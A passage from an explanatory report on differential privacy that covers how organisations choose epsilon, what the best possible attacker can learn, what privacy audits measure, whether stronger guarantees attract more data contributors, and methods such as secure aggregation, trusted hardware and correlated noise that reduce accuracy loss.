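- Some ran simulations to find a value that gave enough accuracy for their product.
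- Some started from an earlier system and chose the value that gave the same accuracy.
- One worked out how an attacker might identify people and what it would take to prevent this.
- One picked a total of ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ and called the choice arbitrary.

Dwork and colleagues conclude that almost all of them "err on the side of utility over privacy", and attribute this to the organisations' incentives. Only the team that started by considering the attacker put privacy first. It found that it had more than enough accuracy at the privacy level it wanted, and could even collect less data. Its experience suggests that some organisations that start from accuracy settle for weaker guarantees than they have to. The arbitrarily chosen 0.1 gives a stronger guarantee than most of the values in the first table.

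The interviews are ten years old and the sample is small, but they are still the most direct evidence of motives, because public documents usually give the privacy level without the reasoning. In Nanayakkara and colleagues' study, 16 practitioners browsed descriptions of 21 deployments. One of them most wanted to know what risk had worried the designers and what accuracy they had hoped to achieve.

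These practitioners almost always considered what an epsilon protected when judging it. Some also used the size of the population to guess how accurate the results would be. Practitioners can object to strong guarantees as well as weak ones. One said that a very strong guarantee for a small population was concerning, presumably because the results would be too noisy to use.

Official guidance leaves organisations a lot of room to choose their own privacy levels. Most published values of ε are above 1, the usual limit for strong protection in the guidelines by Near and Darais. When NIST released the final version, it explained that a lack of standards made it hard to assess vendors' promises, such as a claim that nobody could ever be re-identified. Some companies have set their own limits. According to Desfontaines, Microsoft appears to use ε = 4 as a standard for machine learning, covering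 each user's data over six months. A fixed limit like this prevents a team from giving up more privacy for accuracy, however valuable the gain would be.

The census, Google's procedure and the interviews show that accuracy needs often influence epsilon and sometimes raise it. They can't show that data holders would choose weak guarantees for themselves. A phone owner decides only whether to take part, while the platform gets most of the benefit of a better model and bears little of the privacy risk.

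The published values are also a biased sample. They leave out projects that abandoned differential privacy because the model became useless, and consortia that rely on contracts and add no noise. Including them would add cases in which the choice was between a strong guarantee and none.

A public register could show some of the privacy levels that projects set. Dwork and colleagues proposed one in 2019, and Harvard's engineering school reports that a register now exists, to which Apple, Microsoft, South Korea's statistics office and others have submitted their own entries. However, the practitioners in Nanayakkara and colleagues' study thought that making such choices public would take effort and carry risk, and organisations with embarrassingly high epsilons have the least reason to submit them.

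### The case against large epsilons

Dwork and colleagues call differential privacy "privacy theatre" when its epsilon is so large that it offers little or no protection. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, Desfontaines shows that at ε = 7, an attacker who starts out 10 percent sure of something about a person can end up more than 99 percent sure.

Dwork and colleagues also argue that large epsilons can't be compared with each other. Suppose a dentist wants to know how many patients floss regularly. Publishing each patient's name and habits gives no privacy guarantee, so epsilon is infinite. Publishing only the exact total also has an infinite epsilon, because an attacker who knows about every patient but one could work out the last one's habits. In practice the two releases are very different. A small epsilon protects people whatever the attacker knows, but a large one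 is almost no guide to how much harm a release could do.

A large ε weakens the formal guarantee but doesn't show that the data are actually exposed. A system with ε = 15 may reveal individuals, as a published list of names would, or reveal little about any one person, as a published total would, and ε alone isn't enough to tell which.

A large epsilon may also be partly due to crude accounting or a few unusual people. Desfontaines imagines a model of hospital stays that needs ε = 42. Better accounting might cut this to 21 without changing the model. That figure might apply only to patients with several visits, while each visit has ε = 7 and each diagnosis ε = 2. If three quarters of the patients came only once, their guarantee would be ε = 7.

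### The best possible attack

For Gaussian noise, it is possible to calculate how well even a perfect attacker could do. Suppose the attacker knows everything about the training except whether one particular phone took part, and that this phone has the largest effect that clipping allows. Without noise, the attacker would always be right. With noise, the two cases produce overlapping bell curves whose centres are √(2ρ) standard deviations apart. If both cases are equally likely, the best guess is right with probability

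Φ(√(2ρ) / 2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x.

An attacker with a low average success rate can still identify a few people with confidence. The last column of the next table therefore shows how many participants the attacker could identify while mistaking at most one in 1,000 non-participants for participants. For the census, the attacker instead has to tell which of two versions of a person's answers is real.

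| Release | ρ | Epsilon at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Best attacker guesses correctly | Best attacker identifies, with 1 in 1,000 false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing without any data | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Keyboard, Portuguese in Brazil | 0.014 | 0.98 | 53% | 0.2% |
| Keyboard, English, 2026 test | 0.215 | 4.1 | 63% | 0.7% |
| Keyboard, English, previous model | 0.641 | 7.5 | 71% | 2.5% |
| Keyboard, Portuguese in Portugal, older method | 1.33 | 11.3 | 79% | 7% |
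| Census redistricting files | 2.63 | 17 | 87% | 21% |
| No noise | no limit | no limit | 100% | 100% |

These figures are far less alarming than the epsilons. At ε = 7.5, the definition allows an observer to go from 50 percent to 99.9 percent sure that a phone took part. With this Gaussian noise, fewer than one in a billion training runs would produce a result that revealing. Epsilon has to cover such extremes because δ is so small. The noise still blocks most of what the attacker could have learned without it, even where the formal guarantee looks nearly meaningless.

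However, protection becomes weak at the higher epsilon values. An attacker who can identify 21 percent of people with few mistakes is a serious threat, but doing so takes much more knowledge than a real attacker has. A real attacker would do worse, though nobody can predict by how much.

The calculation also depends on what the guarantee protects. The keyboard figures are for guarantees that cover all of a phone's data. If a hospital used ρ = 0.215 to protect single records, the best attacker would guess correctly only 63 percent of the time about a patient with one record. A patient with five records could affect the model five times as much, in which case the attacker would be right 95 percent of the time and could identify 58 percent of such patients at the same rate of false accusations.

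### What audits can measure

A privacy audit tests a system by attacking it. In a typical audit, researchers add invented records to the training data in some runs and leave them out in others, then check how reliably they can use an attack to distinguish the two kinds of run. They may also try to reconstruct training records or make a language model repeat memorised text.

The definition of differential privacy turns the result into a number. If the attack correctly identifies a share T of the included records and wrongly accuses a share F of the excluded ones, then T can't exceed e^ε × F + δ. The true epsilon is therefore at least

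ln((T − δ) / F)

If an audit finds a lower bound on epsilon that exceeds the published value, the guarantee is false. An audit can thus reveal mistakes in the formulas or the software, such as those that produced the wrong epsilon for the energy project.

An audit result far below the published epsilon is harder to interpret, because it can occur even when the accounting is exact and the attack is perfect. The best possible attack on the previous English keyboard model, which has a guarantee of ε = 7.5, identifies 2.5 percent of participants while wrongly accusing 0.1 percent of non-participants. That proves only that ε is at least 3.2. If the attacker may wrongly accuse only one non-participant in a million, the same attack proves a lower bound of about 5.0, but measuring such a rare error takes millions of trials.

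Comparisons of real attacks with and without noise support the use of noise, but they provide less evidence about large epsilons. VaultGemma did not repeat training passages as the earlier Gemma models did, but its guarantee of ε ≤ 2 is fairly strong, so the test can't show what would happen at ε = 20. The census attack succeeded 17 percent of the time against the older protection, swapping, but that result doesn't show how often it would succeed against the new noise.

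Desfontaines writes that differential privacy has held up surprisingly well against practical attacks even at large epsilons, both for machine-learning models and for published statistics. He adds that the data are limited and that researchers don't fully understand why. The Gaussian calculation partly explains this, since ordinary outcomes reveal much less than the extreme ones that determine epsilon. But a failed attack is weaker evidence of privacy than a small epsilon, because someone may find a better attack later.

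Desfontaines reports that LinkedIn based the amount of noise in its statistics about individual posts on the results of an attack. His list gives the epsilon only as "in the hundreds". An epsilon that large gives no meaningful formal guarantee, so the evidence of privacy protection depends entirely on how good the attack was.

### What the alternative would be

Desfontaines argues that even ε = 20 is an improvement, because organisations that find an epsilon too large rarely withhold the data. They usually turn to informal methods, such as publishing only groups of at least 20 similar people. These methods put no limit on privacy loss, and attackers have repeatedly broken them. If a weak differential-privacy guarantee fails, its owner can add more noise, whereas fixing an informal method may require a complete redesign.

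The argument that a little noise is better than none holds when the alternative is a release with less protection. It applies to a hospital consortium that would otherwise share unprotected updates, as long as the noise doesn't lead the hospitals to drop other safeguards or admit partners they would not otherwise trust. But a hospital that would otherwise train alone exposes its patients to a new risk by joining at ε = 20.

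A new order bans the US Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using noise to protect privacy in their statistics, as Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. The order could reduce the data available for health policy research, including data from the American Community Survey, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). In August 2026, census officials conceded that the ban would make it impossible to publish some data, as Talking Points Memo reported in *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The bureau still has to protect its respondents, so without noise it has to withhold figures that it could have released in a less accurate form.

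## Do people contribute more when the guarantee is stronger?

The calculations so far mostly keep the group of contributors fixed, so noise can only make the joint model worse. But some people and organisations would contribute nothing without a guarantee. If the guarantee brings in enough of them, the joint model can be more accurate with noise than without it.

### How many more contributors make up for the noise

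In the running example, local noise at ε = 1 multiplies the squared error by 1.75 when each hospital has 100 records. The error is inversely proportional to the number of hospitals, so the guarantee offsets the noise if it attracts 1.75 times as many hospitals. If each hospital had 10,000 records, 1 percent more hospitals would be enough.

Individuals usually have one record each, so local noise reduces accuracy far more. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of people would say yes to a sensitive question. With randomised response, a simple form of local noise, each person's phone reports the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, the phone reports the truth 73 percent of the time. The table compares randomised response with having a trusted party add noise once to the final percentage. The last row assumes a survey that would need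 385 people without noise to get within 5 percentage points of the truth 95 percent of the time.

| Noise | Times as many people needed at ε = 1 | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 4.7 | 400 |
| Central | 1.02 | 2.1 |

If 40 percent of people would share their answer without any guarantee, full participation would give only 2.5 times as many contributors. That isn't enough to offset the accuracy lost to local noise at ε = 1, whereas offsetting central noise at the same ε takes just seven more people.

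A guarantee can also make the estimate less biased, if it persuades people with a stigmatised illness to join who would otherwise stay out.

### What a participant must be paid

Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, put a price on the protection. In their model, a person considers the bad things that a study's results could lead to, such as a higher insurance premium. These things could happen even if the person stays out, and E is their expected cost in that case. Joining a study with a guarantee of ε can multiply the probability of any of them by at most e^ε. The expected cost therefore rises by at most

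(e^ε − 1) × E

and a rational person joins if the analyst pays that much.

In one example, a participant in a study of film ratings fears that someone will publish their ratings. Hsu and colleagues value this harm at $2,500, the minimum damages under a US law on video rental records. They assume a 1 in 10,000 chance that it happens even if the person doesn't join, so E is $0.25. The person would need to be paid 43 cents to join at ε = 1 and about $37 at ε = 5.

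The analyst pays everyone the same amount, based on the highest expected cost, so that the people with the most to fear still take part, unlike in the auctions described earlier.

With N participants and a budget B, the analyst can afford any combination that satisfies

(e^ε − 1) × E × N ≤ B

The second condition is accuracy, because a smaller ε requires more people to average out the noise. The study is feasible if some combination of ε and N meets both conditions. To estimate a percentage to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence, Hsu and colleagues choose ε = 0.0083 and about 20,000 people. A $30,000 budget covers this if E is at most $182.

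### Why a private study can be cheaper

A study without noise needs fewer people but puts each of them at greater risk. Hsu and colleagues assume that attackers would expose 1 in 500 participants in such a study and that researchers would pay each person for that risk, which comes to $5 each for film ratings. They estimate that this study would need at least 115 people and cost $575, while in a study with noise, researchers would pay 20,000 people a fifth of a cent each, or about $40 in total.

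These sample sizes aren't comparable, because 115 is a minimum and 20,000 comes from a cautious approximation. The next table shows the numbers calculated directly for a percentage near 50. It also has a column that includes a dollar paid to each participant for their time, which Hsu and colleagues leave out.

| Guarantee | People needed | Payment for risk, each | Total for risk | Total with $1 each for time |
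|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 385 | $5.00 | $1,925 | $2,310 |
| ε = 1 | 392 | $0.43 | $168 | $560 |
| ε = 0.5 | 415 | $0.16 | $67 | $482 |
| ε = 0.1 | 810 | $0.026 | $21 | $831 |
| ε = 0.0083 | 7,340 | $0.002 | $15 | $7,355 |

At a moderate ε, the private study still costs much less than the unprotected one. Very strong guarantees save almost nothing more on risk payments, because the payment per person shrinks about as fast as the number of people needed grows. When each participant also adds other costs, the total cost is lowest near ε = 0.5.

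The result depends on how likely the harm is without the study. If q is that probability and W is the size of the harm, then E = q × W. The unprotected study pays W/500 per person, so noise lowers the payment per person only if

e^ε − 1 < 1/(500 × q)

This gives very different limits for the four examples that Hsu and colleagues use:

| Data | Feared harm | Chance without joining | Noise lowers the payment if ε is below |
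|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking habits | $1,274 higher premium | 20% | 0.01 |
| Students' grades | $12,500 lower pay | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Film ratings | $2,500 | 0.01% | 3.0 |
| Anonymous social-media accounts | $100,000 | 0.001% | 5.3 |

Smokers often smoke in public, so an insurer may well find out anyway. Differential privacy limits the increase in risk relative to the existing risk, so even a small ε allows a large absolute increase for smokers. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the smoking study isn't feasible on $30,000. With the direct calculation, it would cost about $15,700, which is within the budget but about 16 times the cost of the unprotected study.

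For a study that answers 10,000 questions at once, the analyst's budget rises to $2 million. With film ratings, the analyst can pay 870,000 people $2.24 each at ε = 2.3. Under the paper's figures for anonymous accounts, paying 1.3 million people at ε = 1.5 would cost about $4.5 million. To stay within the budget, the analyst would need an ε of at most about 0.18 and some ten million people. The analyst must therefore offer a much stronger guarantee for anonymous accounts, where the harm is greater.

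Hsu and colleagues call their estimate for the unprotected study very crude. In the film example, a study at ε = 0.5 is still cheaper than the unprotected one as long as the unprotected one would expose more than about 1 in 14,000 participants. The payment formula is also unreliable at large epsilons, where the payment can exceed the harm. At ε = 10, it gives $5,500 for a harm of $2,500.

The larger problem is that real participants don't always behave rationally. People are bad at judging small probabilities, and Hsu and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave up private data for as little as a dollar. If people don't demand more money for a larger risk, reducing the risk doesn't lower what the analyst has to pay them.

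### When people leave as epsilon rises

Many companies collect data without paying for it. If they weaken the privacy guarantee, they can add less noise, but fewer people may contribute. In *The Privacy Elasticity of Behavior*, Dekel, Cummings and colleagues (2022) model a firm that chooses the privacy parameter ε to get the most accurate information, and find that its best choice depends on how strongly participation responds to ε. They measure this response by the privacy elasticity, the percentage change in a behaviour when e^ε rises by 1 percent, which is equivalent to adding about 0.01 to ε.

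A simple version shows how strong the response would have to be. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question with local Laplace noise, a common type whose variance is 2/ε² here, and each additional unit of ε drives away a fixed share of them. The most accurate estimate then comes from these levels:

| Participants lost for each additional unit of ε | Best epsilon for the firm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 |
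| 50% | 2.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 |
| 83% | 1.0 |

A firm that cares only about accuracy would therefore choose ε = 1 only if people's willingness to contribute depended very strongly on the privacy guarantee. But even a mild effect gives the firm a reason to stop raising ε at some point, whereas with a fixed group of contributors it would always prefer less noise.

*Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) also models participation as a choice. Each person holds one sensitive record and decides whether to join a group that shares data, and people differ in how much they mind losing privacy.

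Each person who joins can strengthen the guarantee for the others. If a trusted party adds a fixed amount of noise to a percentage, each answer has less influence as the group grows, so everyone's ε falls. Noise that gives 100 people ε = 1 gives 1,000 people ε = 0.1. Someone who insists on ε = 0.1 will join only if they expect at least 999 others to join. A project can fail because nobody wants to join early, even though everyone would accept the full group's guarantee.

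### What people want protection from

The models assume that people notice the guarantee and care about it. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles tested this in *I need a better description* (2021), using two surveys of 2,424 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each respondent imagined either a friend asking them to give their salary and job title to a pay-transparency initiative, or their doctor asking them to share their medical records with a research charity.

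In the first survey, 1,216 respondents chose the kinds of leak they would want to know more about before deciding whether to share data. For each one, they read that there was no risk, that the risk equalled the chance of someone breaking into their bank account in the next year, or that it was higher than that. The table gives the odds ratio for sharing between people who read "no risk" and those who read "higher", among respondents who cared about that leak. With an odds ratio of 3, the share of willing people would rise from, say, 40 to 67 percent.

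| Who could learn the information | Respondents who cared | Odds ratio, no risk against higher risk | Central noise prevents it | Local noise prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another organisation that receives the data | 60.3% | 1.97 | No | Yes |
| The organisation collecting it | 55.3% | 1.61 | No | Yes |
| Hackers | 52.1% | 2.97 | No | Yes |
| A data analyst at the organisation | 43.5% | 1.23 (not significant) | No | Yes |
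| Readers of published charts | 40.8% | 1.48 (not significant) | Yes | Yes |
| Police with a court order | 39.8% | 2.07 | No | Yes |

Central noise in a typical system prevents only leaks through published results, and reducing that risk had no clear effect on willingness to share. Willingness clearly rose when people were promised protection from hackers, the organisation itself, other organisations and the police. Local noise can provide those protections, but it needs 4.7 times as many people at ε = 1. A project that chooses central noise because it reduces accuracy only slightly may gain few contributors from it.

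Willingness to share also didn't rise steadily as risk fell. For disclosure to other organisations or the police, respondents were no more willing to share when the risk was as low as that of a bank break-in than when it was higher. They became more willing only when there was no risk. For disclosure to hackers, the lower risk increased willingness (odds ratio 1.91), and no risk increased it further. If many people want certainty, moving from ε = 8 to ε = 2 may not persuade them, since no useful ε can promise zero risk.

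### Does mentioning differential privacy help?

In the second survey, 1,208 respondents received the same two requests. A control group read nothing about privacy. The others read that the organisation would use differential privacy, followed by one of six short descriptions of it. Cummings and colleagues wrote or chose these six to represent 76 real descriptions from companies, the press and academic work. The next table compares each group with the control group and gives 95 percent confidence intervals.

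| What the description said | Odds ratio for believing hackers could not learn the data | Odds ratio for sharing |
|---|---|---|
| It is the gold standard of privacy | 1.94 | 1.22 (0.79 to 1.88) |
| It adds statistical noise | 1.96 | 0.96 (0.62 to 1.47) |
| It lets analysts learn from data without compromising individuals | 1.60 (not significant) | 1.48 (0.96 to 2.29) |
| Companies like Apple and Uber use it | 1.86 | 1.08 (0.70 to 1.67) |
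| Joining carries almost no risk | 2.58 | 1.37 (0.89 to 2.12) |
| A technical definition | 1.56 (not significant) | 0.94 (0.61 to 1.45) |

Most descriptions of differential privacy made people expect more protection, but none reliably made them more willing to share. The type of data mattered more, with the odds of sharing 1.67 times as high for salaries as for medical records.

Each group had only about 170 people, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. For example, the results for the description of what analysts can learn are compatible with anything from no benefit to more than doubling the odds. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the descriptions often raised readers' expectations about leaks those readers didn't care about.

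*People want data privacy but don't always know what they're getting* (2020), a Route Fifty article by the same three researchers, reported a much larger effect, with Americans about twice as likely to say they would share if they read one of the definitions. The 2021 results don't support that figure and deserve more weight because they include the full comparison for each description.

Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, found that people shared more when they read about differential privacy. Respondents decided what to tell a health app, from height and weight to income, medication and drug use, and the effect was strongest for the sensitive items. Most people who agreed to share gave the privacy protection as their reason. The most common reasons for refusing were the sensitivity of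 the information, distrust of the technique and fear of a future data breach.

The studies' methods probably explain much of the difference. Xiong and colleagues used longer descriptions and tested whether respondents understood them. They let anyone who failed reread the text, and excluded those who failed twice. Their result shows how a guarantee affects people who understand it, while Cummings and colleagues measured reactions to the kind of sentence a company might put on a sign-up page.

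Descriptions of consequences worked better than descriptions of the noise. One description of consequences told readers that the company would store their data but publish only modified statistics, and that a break-in could still expose their data. Descriptions that focused on the definition of differential privacy or on how the noise works didn't lead more people to share under local noise than under central noise, although local noise protects against more threats.

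This makes it harder to increase contributions honestly. With central noise, an explanation that convinces people hackers can't get their records is false. In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) conclude that existing explanations still don't give people accurate expectations. They designed and tested separate explanations for local and central noise.

### An experiment that varied epsilon

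None of the descriptions in the second survey by Cummings and colleagues included a value of epsilon, so the survey can't show whether a stronger guarantee attracts more people than a weaker one. Dekel and colleagues varied epsilon in a laboratory experiment with 328 participants who each played seven rounds. In each round, a participant decided how much money to give to a group fund that benefited the others, and the experimenters then announced the contribution with random noise added. The privacy levels ranged from ε = 0, where the announcement revealed nothing, through intermediate levels of about 0.5 to 5.3, to no protection.

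The elasticity of giving with respect to e^ε was 0.07, with a standard error of 0.01, so raising ε by 1 increased contributions by about 7 percent. The experimenters also varied the price of giving and found a price elasticity of −0.23. Raising ε by 1 therefore had roughly the same effect as a 26 percent price cut.

Participants in the experiment gave more money when they had less privacy, probably because others could see their generosity. A project would hope for the opposite, but here privacy protected the act of giving rather than sensitive information in the gift. A patient who shares a diagnosis has no similar reason to want others to know. The experiment does show that people can change their behaviour in response to ε when its effects are visible and immediate. Dekel and colleagues suggest that in real settings, the public may know too little about privacy to react to such changes.

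The surveys measured only what people said they would do. Cummings and colleagues chose short scenarios partly because earlier research found that such scenarios predict real behaviour well. But respondents did not actually share any medical records, so both their willingness to share and the effect of the guarantee could be different in a real clinic.

### Hospitals and other organisations

In the two survey scenarios, respondents would get no model in return for their data. Some wanted to help research, and others saw too little benefit to take any risk. Such people may care about accuracy only because they support the research, and they gain almost nothing from a weaker guarantee. Phone users are in between, since they benefit from better word suggestions but get them whether or not their own phone takes part in training.

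Some data holders, such as hospitals in a consortium, use the joint model themselves. *INO-SGD* (2026), which proposes a training method for holders with different epsilons, assumes that these holders will choose the weakest guarantee they find acceptable, because noise reduces the accuracy they joined for. Its example is hospitals that help a medical institute predict heart disease. On this view, holders who don't use the model need payment to accept a weaker guarantee.

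The assumption does not specify what guarantee a hospital finds acceptable, so a guarantee could attract data by meeting a hospital's requirement. If a hospital's lawyers refuse any project with ε above 1, offering ε = 1 instead of no protection would allow the hospital to contribute. In the running example, five hospitals that currently add no noise would need four such members to join to make up for the accuracy lost by adding it. Lowering ε below 1 would bring in nobody else and only reduce accuracy.

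There is little evidence on how many hospitals would refuse to contribute without a differential-privacy guarantee. The survey experiments ask individuals, and the hospital studies start with a fixed group of participants. In *HIV-PrivFed*, the same 13 cities train the joint model at every epsilon, so the study can measure how noise affects the model but not whether any city would have refused without it. The interviews by Kuo and colleagues offer weak evidence that organisations will join without the guarantee, since the platform employee they quote said that contracts and accreditation were enough for its members. But those members had already joined, so any organisations that stayed away because the guarantee was missing would not be among them.

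A consortium could find out whether stronger guarantees increase participation by asking each hospital it invites what epsilon it would require to join, and recording the answers of those that decline. Even when a hospital's managers are willing to join, it loses records if a weak guarantee leads patients to withdraw consent.

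## Which technical methods reduce the loss?

If a consortium can reduce the accuracy lost under a strong privacy guarantee, it may persuade a hospital with strict privacy requirements to join. The techniques for doing this differ in whom the hospital has to trust, and some also change the epsilon it would choose.

### Adding the noise once

In the running example, each of the five hospitals adds local noise with a variance of 0.75 at ε = 1, so the noise in their joint average has a variance of 0.15.

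Suppose the hospitals could combine their clean averages first and add noise only to the result. One record can move its own hospital's average by B/n, but the average of all five by only a fifth of that. The noise can therefore have a fifth of the standard deviation, so its variance is 0.75/25, or 0.03. In general, adding noise once, instead of at each holder, divides the noise part of the squared error by the number of holders.

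| Epsilon | Five hospitals, local noise | Five hospitals, noise added once | Fifty hospitals, local noise | Fifty hospitals, noise added once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.080 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.050 |

A hospital that trains alone has an error of 1.0. For five hospitals that use the plain average, the break-even epsilon falls from 0.43 to 0.19.

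### Sharing the noise through secure aggregation

A trusted party could add the single draw of noise, but it would see every hospital's unprotected update. Secure aggregation removes the need for such a party. In a common version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts from its own. Each message then looks random to the server, but the secret numbers cancel when the server adds the messages.

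*DisAgg* (2026) describes how to combine this with noise, an approach called distributed differential privacy. Each hospital adds a share of the noise, and only the total contains enough to meet the guarantee. As *DP-Hype* (2025) explains, if n holders each add Gaussian noise with a variance of σ²/n, the sum has a variance of σ². In the running example, each hospital adds noise with a variance of 0.15 instead of 0.75. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), the guarantee holds even against a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can.

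The hospitals have to trust each other instead. If one of the five leaves out its noise, or reveals it to the server, the others' guarantee weakens from ε = 1 to about 1.12. If four do, it weakens to about 2.2. The hospitals can guard against this by adding larger shares of noise. To tolerate two dishonest members, each adds a third of the required total, which raises the noise part of the error from 0.03 to 0.05. Lyu and colleagues note more generally that distributed noise helps only if a sufficient fraction of the participants is honest.

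Secure aggregation also adds computation and communication. For this reason, Lyu and colleagues doubted in 2020 that cryptographic methods would suit large projects. The burden is lighter between a few organisations, and *DP-Hype* treats it as small. Many protocols also round the updates, because they calculate in a finite field, a limited set of whole numbers. *Perfectly-Private Analog Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2025) avoids finite fields. In a simulated collaboration between organisations, its protocol was nearly as accurate as ordinary averaging and more accurate than a finite-field version. The protocol assumes that every party takes part in every round.

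Hospitals normally train for many steps before they send an update. Under record-level privacy, however, existing methods generally required them to communicate at every step to get the full benefit of shared noise. *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Heikkilä, 2024) gives a new analysis that lets hospitals take several local steps and still count each other's noise toward their privacy guarantees. This improves accuracy when the number of communication rounds is limited.

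### How shared noise changes the choice

When each hospital chooses its own level of local noise, it adds too much, because the noise protects only its own patients but lowers everyone's accuracy. With shared noise, each hospital's noise protects every hospital's patients as well as lowering everyone's accuracy, so identical hospitals would choose the same total whether they decided alone or together.

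If all five hospitals have an accuracy weight of 5, the formulas give ε ≈ 0.62, exactly what each would choose alone with local noise. But sharing the noise cuts the squared error from 0.59 to 0.28, which is also lower than the 0.37 under the best agreement with local noise.

The result assumes that the hospitals use the published average unchanged. A hospital knows its own noise, so it could subtract that noise from a single published average and again add as much as it liked with no loss to itself.

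Hospitals that value accuracy differently face another problem, because any of them can add noise to the total but none can remove what others added. If one hospital has an accuracy weight of 1 and the other four have a weight of 5, the first adds noise until the total reaches the level it prefers. Everyone then gets ε ≈ 0.42, and the error rises to 0.37. The other four are still much better off than they would be alone.

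### Trusted hardware

According to *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), projects until recently had to either add excessive noise on each device or assume that the service provider was honest. Trusted execution environments offer a third option. They are protected areas of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read, and they can prove to outsiders what software they are running.

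Daly and colleagues explain that in Google's keyboard system, each phone encrypts its training data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to those programs. One of them trains the model and adds the noise. Because the list is public, anyone can inspect the code and check the privacy guarantee. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) reports that Google had already used similar hardware for usage statistics.

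A server can't check how much noise a holder added, and payment schemes can only work around this problem. This method solves it by having the program draw the noise, and no holder can add extra, leave some out or subtract its own share afterwards. Each holder decides only whether to accept the published epsilon.

Much of Google's gain in accuracy came from better scheduling. In the old system, phones trained when they were available. Training a Japanese model this way reached only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones in 38 days. The new system collected data from 17.8 million in about six days, and Google could then schedule when to use each phone's data. For an English model, this cut the maximum number of rounds per phone from 8 to 3 and raised the minimum gap between a phone's rounds from 561 rounds to 1,822. For the same guarantee (ρ = 0.232 after 5,000 rounds), the noise multiplier,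 which sets the amount of noise, fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

Five hospitals can't get this part of the gain, because each is needed in nearly every round. They could still use the hardware to add noise once, and the errors would match those in the table for a trusted party.

This approach requires trust in the chip maker. The guarantees in Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* depend on the hardware being correct, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current versions have known security limitations. Google has used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, and larger ones may need protected graphics processors. Hospitals may also object to sending even encrypted records off-site. They could instead send only their updates to the protected hardware, as Meta does in an earlier system for phones.

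### Noise that cancels across rounds

Training releases a new model in each round, and ordinary private training adds independent noise each time. This noise accumulates in the final model. Correlated-noise methods make each round's noise cancel part of the noise added earlier.

Suppose training takes 100 rounds and uses each record in only one of them. If each round adds independent noise with a variance of 1, the noise in the sum of all the updates has a variance of 100. Now suppose each round adds a new draw of noise and subtracts 90 percent of the previous round's draw. An observer could use this correlation to remove some of the noise, so each draw needs about 5.3 times the variance to keep the same privacy guarantee. Most of the noise still cancels in the sum, leaving a variance of only about 10.

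The gain depends on how often training reuses a record. If every record takes part in all 100 rounds, the same correlation makes the noise variance 1.7 times as large as it would be with independent draws. Google therefore benefits from the long gaps between a phone's contributions. A hospital can also space out the uses of each record by going through its records in a fixed order, but a hospital with 100 records has to reuse them after a few rounds, so it gains less.

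*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla and Upadhyay, 2025) reports that companies use correlated-noise methods at global scale. These include the newer method that strengthened the guarantees of Google's keyboard models. Such methods can require few extra computing resources. *DP-λCGD* (2026) links each step's noise only to the step before and needs essentially the same memory as ordinary private training. It was more accurate than ordinary private training and competitive with methods that use more elaborate correlations.

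Choosing the best correlation is still difficult. Researchers pick the one that gives the lowest value in a formula for the total error. *Learning Rate Scheduling with Matrix Factorization for Private Training* (2025), for example, adapts the formula to training with a changing step size. But *DP-λCGD* notes that a low value on such measures doesn't reliably mean an accurate model.

Correlated noise doesn't change who bears the damage from a holder's noise, and a holder that sets its own epsilon would use part of the accuracy gain to get more privacy. Under the running example's formulas, if the noise needed for the same guarantee did a tenth of the damage, a hospital would choose an epsilon 44 percent lower, and the noise part of its error would still fall by about two thirds.

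### Starting from public data

A project can train a model on public data first, without noise, and use the private records only to adapt it. The private phase then has less to learn and can leave most of the model unchanged. The noise part of the squared error is proportional to the number of parameters trained in the private phase, so adapting 100,000 of a model's 100 million parameters cuts that part about a thousandfold.

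In *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023), pretraining on public data improved the result by 3.73 in ordinary training and by 38.94 in private training, even though the public data differed from the task data. The paper also constructs a theoretical example in which private training can't succeed without public data.

*Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022) raises two objections. The first is that "public" web pages contain personal information that people never meant for this use, and a model may memorise it. A hospital could then truthfully promise ε = 1 for its patients while the joint model repeats private details about other people from the web.

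The second objection is that published gains may not carry over to sensitive data. Researchers usually test on "private" datasets that are no more sensitive than the public ones and often resemble them. Medical records may look very different from anything on the web. In the earlier experiment with new Wikipedia articles, private fine-tuning taught the model little or nothing about recent AI topics, which fits this concern.

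Starting from a public pretrained model can considerably lower the epsilon a data holder would choose, because fewer parameters may need training. In the simple model of a selfish hospital, the best epsilon grows with the fourth root of the number of trained parameters, so training a ten-thousandth as many would cut it to a tenth. But the pretrained model also helps a hospital that trains alone.

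### Different guarantees within one model

If all data holders share one epsilon, the strictest holder's requirement applies to everyone. Individualised guarantees apply it only to that holder. *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (2026) traces the idea to the well-studied fact that people have different attitudes to privacy.

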